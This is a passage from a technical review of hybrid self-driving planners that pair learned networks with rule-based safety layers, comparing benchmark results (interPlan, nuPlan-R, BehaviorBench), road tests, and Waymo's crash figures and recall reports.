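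The radar also changes perception somewhat, since the original VAD uses only cameras. Adding a radar is sensible because it can detect objects that the cameras miss, but its use makes it harder to attribute the gain to the rules alone. The system is also too slow for a real car. VAD takes 132 ms per step and the planning adds 100 ms, while the simulator needs a new command every 50 ms and pauses until it arrives.

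### When the rules read a wrong map

Without an extra sensor, rules can only catch errors that show up in the perception output. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) starts from a frozen camera-only planner that also predicts a map of its surroundings. In most of the planner's failures, the car crossed the road edge by a few decimetres where the predicted map still showed road, so rules that relied on the map could not catch the error.

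The first correction was a set of simple rules that read this map. The rules stop the car behind a vehicle ahead, keep it stopped until that vehicle moves away, and keep its plan on the predicted road. In 3,625 short simulated scenes, the number with an at-fault collision or a road exit fell only from 103 to 90. The average score also dropped, from 0.936 to 0.924, because the rules held some cars back and they fell behind the human driver. On the challenge's hidden test scenes, the same rules raised the score from 0.921 to 0.971, so their effect on the score depends heavily on the scenes.

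Shu and colleagues got a larger improvement from learning. They trained a second trajectory output on the true road edges, which it doesn't need while driving. Together with some further rules, this output reduced the number of failed scenes to 45. The rules couldn't correct a road edge that was wrong in their input, but training could teach the planner to keep a margin from the edge.

The base model also matters. Hu and colleagues' layers improved UniAD and a third planner too, but each was tested on only 11 routes. A much stronger planner may have less to gain. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added five rules that limit throttle and steering to TransFuser v6, a newer model that scores 94.5 on Bench2Drive by itself. With the rules, its score fell to 89 and its success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. These rules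 can only restrict the car, whereas Hu and colleagues' optimizer can also get a stalled car moving, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But when a planner already completes nearly every route, rules have few failures to prevent, and unnecessary interventions can still reduce progress.

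## Tests in unfamiliar conditions: rare scenes, other vehicles and more realistic traffic

Engineers tuned most of these rule layers on nuPlan, where following the lane at a sensible speed is usually enough. PDM-Closed never changes lanes and still scores 92 on Val14. That score doesn't measure how well the rules work when something blocks the lane, when the vehicle is of a different type, or when the surrounding traffic doesn't follow the IDM formula.

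### interPlan

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first looked for hard cases in the existing data by running PDM-Closed on Val14 and examining the 51 scenarios where it scored below 60. In 20 of these, the simulation caused the low score, because the car began off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In 8, the IDM traffic drove unsafely, for example by running a red light. In 13, PDM-Closed failed at something basic, such as moving off from a stop line. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change.

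They therefore built a new benchmark, interPlan, by editing nuPlan recordings. They added cones, parked vehicles, stopped buses and pedestrians, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes to reach it. interPlan has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types:

- a construction zone
- a crash site
- pedestrians who step into the road, for instance at a bus stop
- a parked vehicle that the car can nudge around
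- a parked vehicle that the car must overtake through the oncoming lane
- lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic

The pedestrians start walking when the tested car approaches, so a planner always has a chance to react. In the lane-change scenes, some of the other drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, while others ignore it until it has fully merged. The score is nuPlan's with a few changes. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, the share of required lane changes that the car completes counts towards the weighted average, and driving on the oncoming side doesn't lower the score at crash sites or when overtaking. No planner was trained on these scenes.

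| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Construction | Crash site | Pedestrians | Nudge | Overtake | Light traffic | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| GameFormer | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| DTPP | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| IDM | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
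| IDM with a lane-change rule | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 21 | 70 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

PDM-Closed has the best score in the table at 42, down from 92 on Val14, and even 42 overstates how well it drove. In the 30 lane-change scenes it never reached the lane it needed, but it earned 62 points each time for following the wrong lane safely and comfortably. These scenes supply more than half of its total.

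PDM-Closed's sideways offsets are often enough to get around a badly parked car, so it scores 74 in those scenes. Overtaking takes a larger shift, and PDM-Closed managed it only in the easiest of the ten scenes, which had no oncoming traffic. At the crash sites it stopped behind the wrecked cars and stayed there. The rules worked as intended, since stopping is better than hitting a wreck, but none of the 15 proposals led past the obstacle.

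The pedestrian scenes are more worrying, because PDM-Closed scored 48 there and plain IDM scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues blame PDM-Closed's short look-ahead. They say it compares speeds over only the next 2 seconds, and that in two scenes a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that window. (Dauner and colleagues describe a 2-second window only for the emergency brake.) At 50 km/h a car covers 28 m in 2 seconds, but it needs 32 m to stop at 3 m/s², the comfortable deceleration in IDM. In another scene PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them. It could do this because it considers sideways offsets, which help with parked cars, while IDM could only brake.

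Hallgarten and colleagues added a lane-change rule to IDM, but the overall score stayed at 31. The rule, MOBIL, is a hand-written criterion for when a lane change is safe. With it, the car reached the correct lane in 52% of the lane-change scenes, more often than with any other planner in the table, but it caused collisions in 20% of them. Sometimes the controller couldn't settle into the new lane without oscillating, and sometimes the rule wrongly assumed that a car approaching from behind would brake.

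GameFormer, a hybrid with an optimizer, scored only 11. It stayed on the road in 30% of the lane-change scenes, so a rule layer that adds over 60 points on nuPlan's ordinary scenes helped little here.

### Does interPlan measure rare scenes or PDM-Closed's gaps?

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, argue that many "hard" scenes are hard only for a planner with PDM-Closed's particular limits. The case is easiest to make for Test14-hard, since its makers selected the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst. To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues wrote RAD, an extension of PDM-Closed with five changes:

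- **Fresh routes.** PDM-Closed's published code picks its centre lines only at the first step of a run. RAD searches the map again at every step.
- **Neighbouring lanes.** RAD also generates proposals along adjacent lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic.
- **Distance to the goal.** The score rewards proposals that end closer to the destination.
- **Recorded manoeuvres.** RAD adds a fixed set of typical trajectories, made by clustering human drives from nuPlan's training data.
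- **Relaxed rules.** When RAD detects a blocked road, it lowers the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against the traffic.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed, and 80.5 against 75.2 on Test14-hard in reactive mode. It uses no neural network, though it does depend on some data in the form of recorded manoeuvres. Ghosh and colleagues also trained LAD, a planner built on a small language model, which scored 40 on interPlan by itself. The hybrid of the two, RAD-LAD, scored 74, so better rules raised the interPlan score by 30 points and adding the network raised it by another 2.

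This is good evidence that we can infer little about rule-based planning in general from PDM-Closed's low interPlan score. It is weaker evidence that rules can handle rare scenes, because Ghosh and colleagues knew the scene types before they wrote RAD. interPlan had been public since 2024, and RAD's changes closely match its categories. The case for learning rests on situations that no benchmark has listed yet. RAD also loses little in this test by relaxing the rule against oncoming lanes, since interPlan waives the penalty at crash sites and when overtaking.

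Ghosh and colleagues also compare both planners' reactive scores on Test14-hard with the recorded human's non-reactive score of 86. PDM-Closed falls 10.8 points short of that and RAD 5.4, which they take as a sign that RAD closes much of the gap to human driving. In reactive mode, however, the recorded human scores only 69, below both planners. The claim that RAD is also slightly better on ordinary driving depends on which of two tables one uses. One gives PDM-Closed 92.12 and RAD 92.31 on Val14, but the other gives PDM-Closed 93.20.

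### Hybrids on interPlan

Three hybrid designs add other sources of proposals to PDM-Closed. The table gives their interPlan scores, along with those of PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, the hybrid that Mosaic combines with PDM-Closed.

| Scene type | PDM-Closed | Language model + PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* | Mosaic | SAH-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 18 | 27 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| Crash site | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 44 |
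| Pedestrians | 48 | 48 | 78 | 86 | 47 |
| Nudge | 74 | 93 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Overtake | 9 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 78 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 81 | 68 | 65 | 64 |
| Lane change, medium | 62 | 48 | 41 | 62 | 63 |
| Lane change, heavy | 62 | 80 | 39 | 63 | 63 |
| **All 80 scenes** | **42** | **53** | **44** | **54** | **64** |

Hallgarten and colleagues built a planner in which a language model reads a text description of the scene once a second and picks one of five behaviours: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then plans ten times a second around the centre line and offset for that behaviour. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, the planner scored 53. The car reached the right lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes but caused a collision in 13% of them. It also tended to alternate between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.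 The score also depended on the language model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 48, and GPT-3.5 scored 40, below PDM-Closed alone. When the language models wrote the trajectories themselves, they scored between 16 and 22.

Mosaic chooses at each step between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*. Le Large and colleagues report a score of 54.10 for Mosaic, against 44.05 for FlowDrive* and 42.68 for PDM-Closed with Mosaic's collision check. They consider this gain the best evidence for their design, since neither planner is reliable on these scenes. But more than half of the gain over FlowDrive* comes from the lane-change scenes in medium and heavy traffic, where Mosaic scored 62 and 63, almost exactly what PDM-Closed gets for staying in its lane. Falling back on a planner that doesn't try to change lanes is sensible in dense traffic, but the car still doesn't get where it needs to go.

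Most of the remaining gain comes from the crash sites, where Mosaic scored 29.80 by combining two planners that each scored zero alone. Probably one planner gets the car part of the way around the wreck and the other continues from there. However, a score of 29.80 over ten scenes could come from as few as three successes. If the ten scenes were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

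The same caution applies to every column in the table. A single scene can change the score for its scene type by ten points and the overall score by 1.25. PDM-Closed's score on the pedestrian scenes is 48 in one paper, 54 with Mosaic's stricter check and 29 in Fan and colleagues' test of SAH-Drive's parts. The recorded human drive isn't a useful reference point either. Replaying it scores 14.76, presumably because the human never had to avoid the objects that interPlan adds.

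SAH-Drive, Fan and colleagues' planner, has the highest score of the three hybrids at 64. It does very well at construction zones and overtaking, where PDM-Closed gets stuck, and equals PDM-Closed on pedestrians. On ordinary scenes it scores slightly lower than PDM-Closed. In reactive mode it scored 90 against 92 on Val14 and 87 against 91 on Test14. On Test14-hard it scored higher, with 83 against 75.

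Switching between the two planners explains little of this result. SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan, compared with 62 using only its learned planner and 40 using only its rules. The two-point gain over the learned planner could come from two scenes. When Fan and colleagues put PLUTO's network into the same switching scheme, its interPlan score rose only from 48 to 49, while PlanTF's rose from 33 to 40.

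So most of the gain comes from the small diffusion model, which receives only the car's recent motion as input, with no map and no other road users. It can't evaluate a scene, but it supplies varied, drivable trajectories. PDM-Closed's scoring formula then picks the best one, so even the "learned side" depends heavily on rules. RAD improved in a similar way when it added recorded manoeuvres and neighbouring lanes to the list of proposals. Both results suggest that PDM-Closed fails on interPlan mainly because its list of proposals is too short, while its scoring formula still works reasonably well.

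The score of 64 also looks somewhat fragile. Fan and colleagues tried three network sizes, which scored 53, 64 and 56 on interPlan, and the published version is the best of the three. Training on five times as much data lowered the score from 65 to 61, and training on ten times as much lowered it to 59. When developers choose a planner's settings by its score on 80 scenes, it will probably do a little worse on 80 new ones.

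### Delivery vehicles

Rules also contain assumptions about the vehicle. On data from delivery vehicles, PLUTO scored 87.77 without its rule layer and 83.49 with it, whereas the same kind of rule layer added between 4 and 17 points in PLUTO's nuPlan tests. GameFormer still did much better with its rules on the delivery-vehicle data, scoring 51.35 with them and 22.41 without.

GameFormer's gain is unsurprising because its network depends heavily on the optimizer. PLUTO's network already drives well, which helps explain its loss. The rules have fewer failures to prevent, and the score can drop each time they overrule a good proposal. The network's confidence also carries little weight in PLUTO's total score, so a slightly inaccurate rule score can easily outweigh it.

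The rule score could be wrong on a different vehicle for several reasons. The rule layer's simulation of each proposal depends on the vehicle's length, wheelbase and braking, and its comfort limits and progress reward reflect how a passenger car drives in a city. The loss could plausibly be in comfort, because the rule layer already made PLUTO somewhat less comfortable on nuPlan. The total scores don't show whether comfort or safety got worse, which matters because a rule layer that makes a van brake more often may still be worth having, but not if it makes the van crash more often.

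### Replacing the IDM traffic

In nuPlan's reactive mode, all the other cars follow the IDM formula, which is also the basis of PDM-Closed. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces IDM with a diffusion model trained on recorded driving. At each step, the simulator ranks the surrounding cars by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The model drives the highest-ranked cars, and the others replay the recording.

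The learned traffic resembles real traffic more closely than IDM traffic does. Its cars follow a wider range of paths, and the distribution of times to collision is much closer to the recorded one, whereas IDM traffic is too cautious. Peng and colleagues describe a junction where an IDM car follows its centre line straight into the tested car's path, while a learned car adjusts its turn to make room. When Diffusion Planner drove the tested car, the car's collision rate was 2.33% in IDM traffic and 1.45% in learned traffic, close to the 1.53% in the replayed recordings.

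Peng and colleagues then ran eight planners, along with the recorded human drives, in both kinds of traffic. The table shows reactive scores for some of them, and the last column gives scores from other papers on Test14-hard when all traffic replays the recording.

| Planner | Test14, IDM traffic | Test14, learned traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, learned traffic | Test14-hard, replayed traffic |
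|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 | 86 |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 56 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 | 66 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner, no rules | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76 |

When a learned model controls the surrounding traffic, the rule-based planners score lower and most of the purely learned ones score higher. One learned planner, an older network that works from images of the map, loses a point or two. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed drops from well above Diffusion Planner and PlanTF to below both, but on ordinary Test14 scenes it stays ahead.

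IDM traffic could make a planner like PDM-Closed look better than it is, for two reasons. An IDM car stays in the centre of its lane and changes speed only for what is directly ahead, so the planner's forecast of constant speed and heading is often nearly right. Real drivers cut in, change lanes and nudge around each other, which makes that forecast less accurate. IDM traffic also puts learned planners at a disadvantage, because they were trained on scenes with human drivers, and IDM cars end up in places where human drivers would not be.

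Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based post-processing also benefits from the simpler traffic, because the score of PDM-Hybrid, the only hybrid planner they tested, fell in more realistic traffic. But PDM-Hybrid behaves like PDM-Closed in closed loop. They did not test PLUTO, FlowDrive* or Diffusion Planner with their own rule layers, so it is unknown whether the 8 to 12 points that rules add to these planners in Val14's reactive mode would persist there.

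The scores in learned traffic, in the last column, are another reason for caution. Nearly all are within about two points of the replay scores. PlanTF is the exception, with 73 in learned traffic and 69 in replay. Some similarity is expected, because realistic traffic should do roughly what the recorded traffic did when the tested car drives like the recorded human. But PDM-Closed drives differently from the recorded human and its score is still close to its replay score, so the learned traffic may be reacting only a little. If so, part of the learned planners' gain comes from networks memorising how the recorded cars behave, as Wang and colleagues suspected in FlowDrive's training.

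### Handing over when every rule-made proposal fails

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, test planners against eight kinds of traffic. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, uses a large set of recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. One test set has 1,000 scenes with many interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns, and another has 1,000 random scenes. A planner scores zero if it causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane.

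Their hybrid planner combines PDM-Closed with a policy trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. The policy practised by driving among copies of itself, with rewards only for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. At every step the hybrid does the following:

1. PDM-Closed generates and scores its 15 proposals.
2. If at least one scores above zero, the car drives the best one.
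3. If all 15 score zero, the policy takes over. The planner simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and drives the one with the best score.

This handover needs no thresholds for "poor" or "excellent", unlike SAH-Drive's. The learned policy drives only when the rules produce no plan. The table shows results on the interactive scenes for five of the eight kinds of traffic. SMART is a network that imitates recorded traffic, and "cautious" is a learned policy with a low speed limit and large safety margins.

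| Traffic | Score, PDM-Closed | Score, policy alone | Score, hybrid | At-fault crashes, PDM-Closed | At-fault crashes, policy alone | At-fault crashes, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 30.4 | 47.2 | 62.9 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Copies of the policy | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 6.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
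| Replayed recording | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 3.1% | 21.2% | 11.5% |

The hybrid scored best in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, but the policy alone narrowly beat it among cautious drivers. A car that waits safely behind a blocked lane gets a zero, just like one that crashes, so PDM-Closed's low scores don't mean that it drove dangerously. In IDM traffic it caused a crash in 1.7% of the scenes but reached its goal in only 25%, compared with 77% for the hybrid.

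These results suggest that IDM traffic doesn't always inflate the scores of planners built on IDM. In the interactive scenes, PDM-Closed scored higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars, even though SMART is the most realistic of the simulated traffic models by Distelzweig and colleagues' measurements. In the random scenes, it scored 61 among SMART cars and 64 among IDM cars. The effect of changing the traffic model seems to depend on the scenes and the score as well as the planner.

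The handover made much less difference on nuPlan. The hybrid scored 92.5 on Val14, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed, and 43.2 on interPlan, against 41.7. It crashed less often on interPlan, but the share of scenes where the car made enough progress stayed at about 80%, so the policy did not get it past the obstacles. One possible reason is that nuPlan's simulator was too slow for the one-second simulations, so the planner used the policy's most likely action instead. Another is that PDM-Closed may still have had a proposal with a score above zero, in which case the policy never took over.

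In replayed traffic, the hybrid caused crashes in 11.5% of the interactive scenes, nearly four times PDM-Closed's rate, though it scored higher because it reached its goal far more often. This test exaggerates the danger, because replayed cars can't make room for anyone. But the policy had learned to drive among copies of itself, which do make room. Distelzweig and colleagues found that its crash rate among those copies was close to zero throughout training. In IDM traffic the rate stayed about ten times as high, with no steady improvement over 100 billion steps of experience. The policy takes over when the rule-based planner forecasts that all its options will fail, which is when a wrong guess about the other drivers is most dangerous.

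## Hybrid designs on public roads

Researchers can replay a simulated scene with and without the rules, as in the tests that switched off Mosaic's collision check, but they can't repeat a scene exactly on a real road. Public roads do expose a planner to real perception errors and real drivers, who don't follow IDM. Two research papers describe their rule layers in detail but report fewer than 200 miles of driving between them, while companies with large fleets describe their safety checks in a few sentences.

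### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving group that belonged to Toyota. The network outputs one trajectory, and a hand-written fallback layer tests it before the car follows it:

- **Physical limits.** Acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering must stay within bounds that the team found by testing the vehicle.
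- **Traffic rules.** The trajectory may not run a red light or stop sign, take another vehicle's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions.** The car may not overlap the forecast position of another road user, or come too close in distance or time. The forecasts come from a separate prediction module.

If the network's trajectory passes the tests, the car drives it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that keep a steady speed, keep a distance from the car ahead, or make an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these and picks the passing one closest to the network's trajectory. The rules therefore change the driving only when the network's trajectory fails a test, whereas PLUTO's rule score influences every choice.

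In simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving, the layer made a large difference.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

These collisions include passing within 5 cm of a road edge, so the network's rate of one every 11 miles sounds worse than it was. The remaining rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles is also rough because it is based on few events. If the cars averaged 15 to 20 mph, the test covered 1,200 to 1,600 miles and recorded about five to seven collisions.

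The fallback layer corrected some of the network's mistakes. The network cut corners, treated buses as if they were the size of cars, and sometimes failed to yield near traffic lights. Vitelli and colleagues say it failed to yield because the car was nudged off its recorded position during training. They also describe a failure the layer missed, in which the network brought the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from lane boundaries and didn't fully allow for errors in the forecast.

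With the rule-based layer on, collisions stayed near zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of data. Vitelli and colleagues present this as an advantage because a team can safely test an immature network. It also means that a low crash rate for the whole system isn't evidence that the network is good. They published no result for the fallback planner driving alone, so the network's contribution is unclear.

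They then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and edged around parked cars, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the network drives safely more than 90% of the time. But 7.9% measures how often the tests rejected a trajectory, and they may have rejected some harmless trajectories and passed some dangerous ones. The paper gives no count of false alarms or safety-driver takeovers. Even if the car had no crashes in 150 miles, its true crash rate could have been as high as 20 per 1,000 miles, more than four times the simulated rate.

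### DriveIRL

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from Motional that swaps the roles of rules and learning. Hand-written code generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration, and a rule-based filter discards the unsafe ones. A small network, trained on about 550 hours of driving in Las Vegas, then scores the rest and picks one. The training used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what human drivers value from their choices.

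The filter checks whether the car could still stop safely if it followed a proposal for one second and then braked. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start, while the car itself brakes at only 2.5 m/s², with a limit on jerk. The gap to the vehicle ahead must never fall below 1.5 m. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, a proposal to hold that speed passes only if the gap is at least about 21 m, whereas the IDM planner described earlier aims for 16 m. The filter is fairly cautious, but it only protects against running into the vehicle ahead.

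In 3,000 simulated test scenes with replayed traffic, the filter lowered the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and the tailgating rate from 1.7% to 0.6%, but slightly reduced comfort and progress. If the collision rates are shares of scenes, there were about nine collisions without the filter and three with it.

The road test is unusual because the team drove the Las Vegas Strip both with and without the filter. Without it, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator had to take over in certain areas, such as construction zones and bus stops, and took over two more times because the car behaved badly. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were required ones. This is only weak evidence that the filter helped, because even if it had made no difference, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing no takeovers for bad behavior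 in 6.9 miles.

### Waymo, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz

Waymo's robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel, so no safety driver can correct a bad plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. The model passes information between its parts as learned vectors, which a hand-written check couldn't read. Waymo therefore has it also output objects, their attributes and road elements, partly to validate trajectories against them.

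Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and stops the car from following one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, gave a reason for this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

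Two details complicate the comparison with research planners. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it isn't purely a set of hand-written rules. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but the 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the model that generates the trajectories. If the layer relies on those signals, one misreading of the scene could affect both the plan and the check.

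DRIVE AV, the Nvidia software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses a different arrangement. Nvidia says an end-to-end model does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. The new Mercedes-Benz S-Class also combines end-to-end AI with parallel classical stacks. The classical side has its own perception as well as its own planner. The tests on predicted maps showed that a rule can't correct a road edge that is wrong in its input, but separate perception might catch such an error unless both stacks misread the same sensor data.

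Neither company discloses how often these checks intervene. Waymo's two posts don't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, and Nvidia's descriptions don't explain how the car chooses when its two stacks disagree. DRIVE AV also covers driver assistance that a human must supervise, so in those cars the driver is another source of corrections.

### What fleet crash rates measure

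Waymo publishes detailed crash figures. According to its safety hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries.

The comparison has known weaknesses. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that go unreported. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and excludes freeways. These weaknesses make the exact percentage doubtful, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

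Other companies' fleets can't serve as a comparison because their mileage is missing. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, counted crashes for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

The rates also can't show whether the learned model or the validation layer deserves the credit. Let $c$ be the number of crashes per million miles if the car always followed the learned model, $m$ the share of these that the layer fails to prevent, and $f$ the number of crashes that the layer itself causes, for instance by braking hard for a false alarm. The rate for the whole system is then

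$$r = c\,m + f$$

Waymo's $r$ of 0.67 could come from a model that alone would have 0.67 crashes per million miles and a layer that never intervened, or from a model that alone would have 60 and a layer that prevented 99% of them but caused another 0.07 through false alarms. The formula is simplified, since the 0.67 also includes crashes that other drivers caused and depends on the sensors, the maps and the choice of roads. It also pools many versions of the software.

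Breaking the crashes down by type helps only a little. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes and were in 88, almost half of all their injury crashes. Braking for false alarms would add front-to-rear crashes when the car behind can't stop in time, but careful cars also get hit from behind sometimes, and the hub's totals don't separate the two causes.

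### Construction zones

Waymo's recall reports give more detail about failures. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

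Waymo describes the defect as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The field for the cause is blank, but the validation layer didn't keep these cars out. If the car didn't recognise the zone, a check that used the same perception would probably have passed the trajectory. If it did recognise the zone, the error was in how the hazards were ranked, and could have come from the learned model, hand-written priorities or the validation layer.

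Waymo updated the software in June to improve recognition of construction zones and give them higher priority. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo issued another update on November 6, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and as of November 30 the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

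The injury figures include none of this because nobody was hurt. So an 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets does not rule out a serious, repeated failure in another kind of driving.

A self-driving car can detect a hazard, or begin to respond to it, and still fail to act safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. A working rule to stop before a detected flood would have prevented the first failure, and a working rule to stay put until the bus's lights went off would have prevented the second.

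### Which logs would separate the parts

Each time the validation layer judges a trajectory, there are four possibilities:

| | Trajectory would have led to a crash | Trajectory was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer intervenes** | Crash prevented, if the replacement is safe | False alarm |
| **Layer stays silent** | Missed danger | Normal driving |

SafetyNet's 7.9% covers the whole top row, without separating prevented crashes from false alarms. Waymo's crash figures mix missed dangers with any crashes that interventions caused. To fill in the table, a company would need three kinds of record:

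- **Interventions:** the rejected trajectory, the test it failed and what the car did instead, with the total mileage.
- **False alarms:** where the other road users actually went afterwards. If the layer braked for a cyclist whom it expected to cross, and the cyclist stayed at the kerb, it was probably a false alarm. This is harder to judge when the other person reacted to the braking.
- **Outcomes with the layer silent:** crashes and near misses in which the layer had raised no objection.

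Simulating the rejected trajectory from the recorded scene would help with the unclear cases, but the result would again depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. A company could also run the layer on cars with safety drivers, without letting it intervene, and compare the trajectories it would have rejected with what happened next.

Switching off the rule-based layer in driverless cars would be a more direct test, but it would be dangerous and slow. If the layer halved injury crashes from 1.34 to 0.67 per million miles, a study would need about 34 million miles with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Records of interventions and near misses would accumulate much faster.

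Waymo lets anyone download the mileage and crash identifiers behind its safety hub. If it also marked whether the layer had intervened in the seconds before each crash, outsiders could sort the roughly 180 injury crashes on that basis.

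## When the planner scores itself with the benchmark's own rules

PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 proposals with a formula that, as Dauner and colleagues say, closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop metric. PLUTO, FlowDrive* and Diffusion Planner's refinement module reuse that formula or a similar one. Ten times a second, these planners choose the trajectory that would probably score highest on nuPlan, which then evaluates the resulting drive. A planner that drives equally well but weighs speed against caution differently will score lower, and testing on more scenarios won't correct the difference.

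### What the scorer and the metric share

In their supplementary material, Dauner and colleagues set out both formulas.

| Term | nuPlan's metric | PDM-Closed's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | multiplier | multiplier, using forecast positions |
| Drivable area | multiplier | multiplier |
| Driving direction | multiplier | multiplier |
| Making progress | multiplier, 0 below 20% of the human's distance | left out |
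| Time to collision | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| Progress | weight 5, relative to the human driver | weight 5, relative to the best proposal |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | left out |
| Comfort | weight 2 | weight 2 |

The two missing terms make little difference. IDM proposals never aim above the speed limit, so nearly all of them would get full marks for it. The 20% test depends on how far the human drove, which a planner can't know while driving. For the same reason, the scorer measures progress against the proposal that gets furthest without breaking any of the three multiplier rules. (Fan and colleagues list slightly different weights for PDM-Closed's score, which the overtaking example earlier used, so versions of the scorer evidently differ.)

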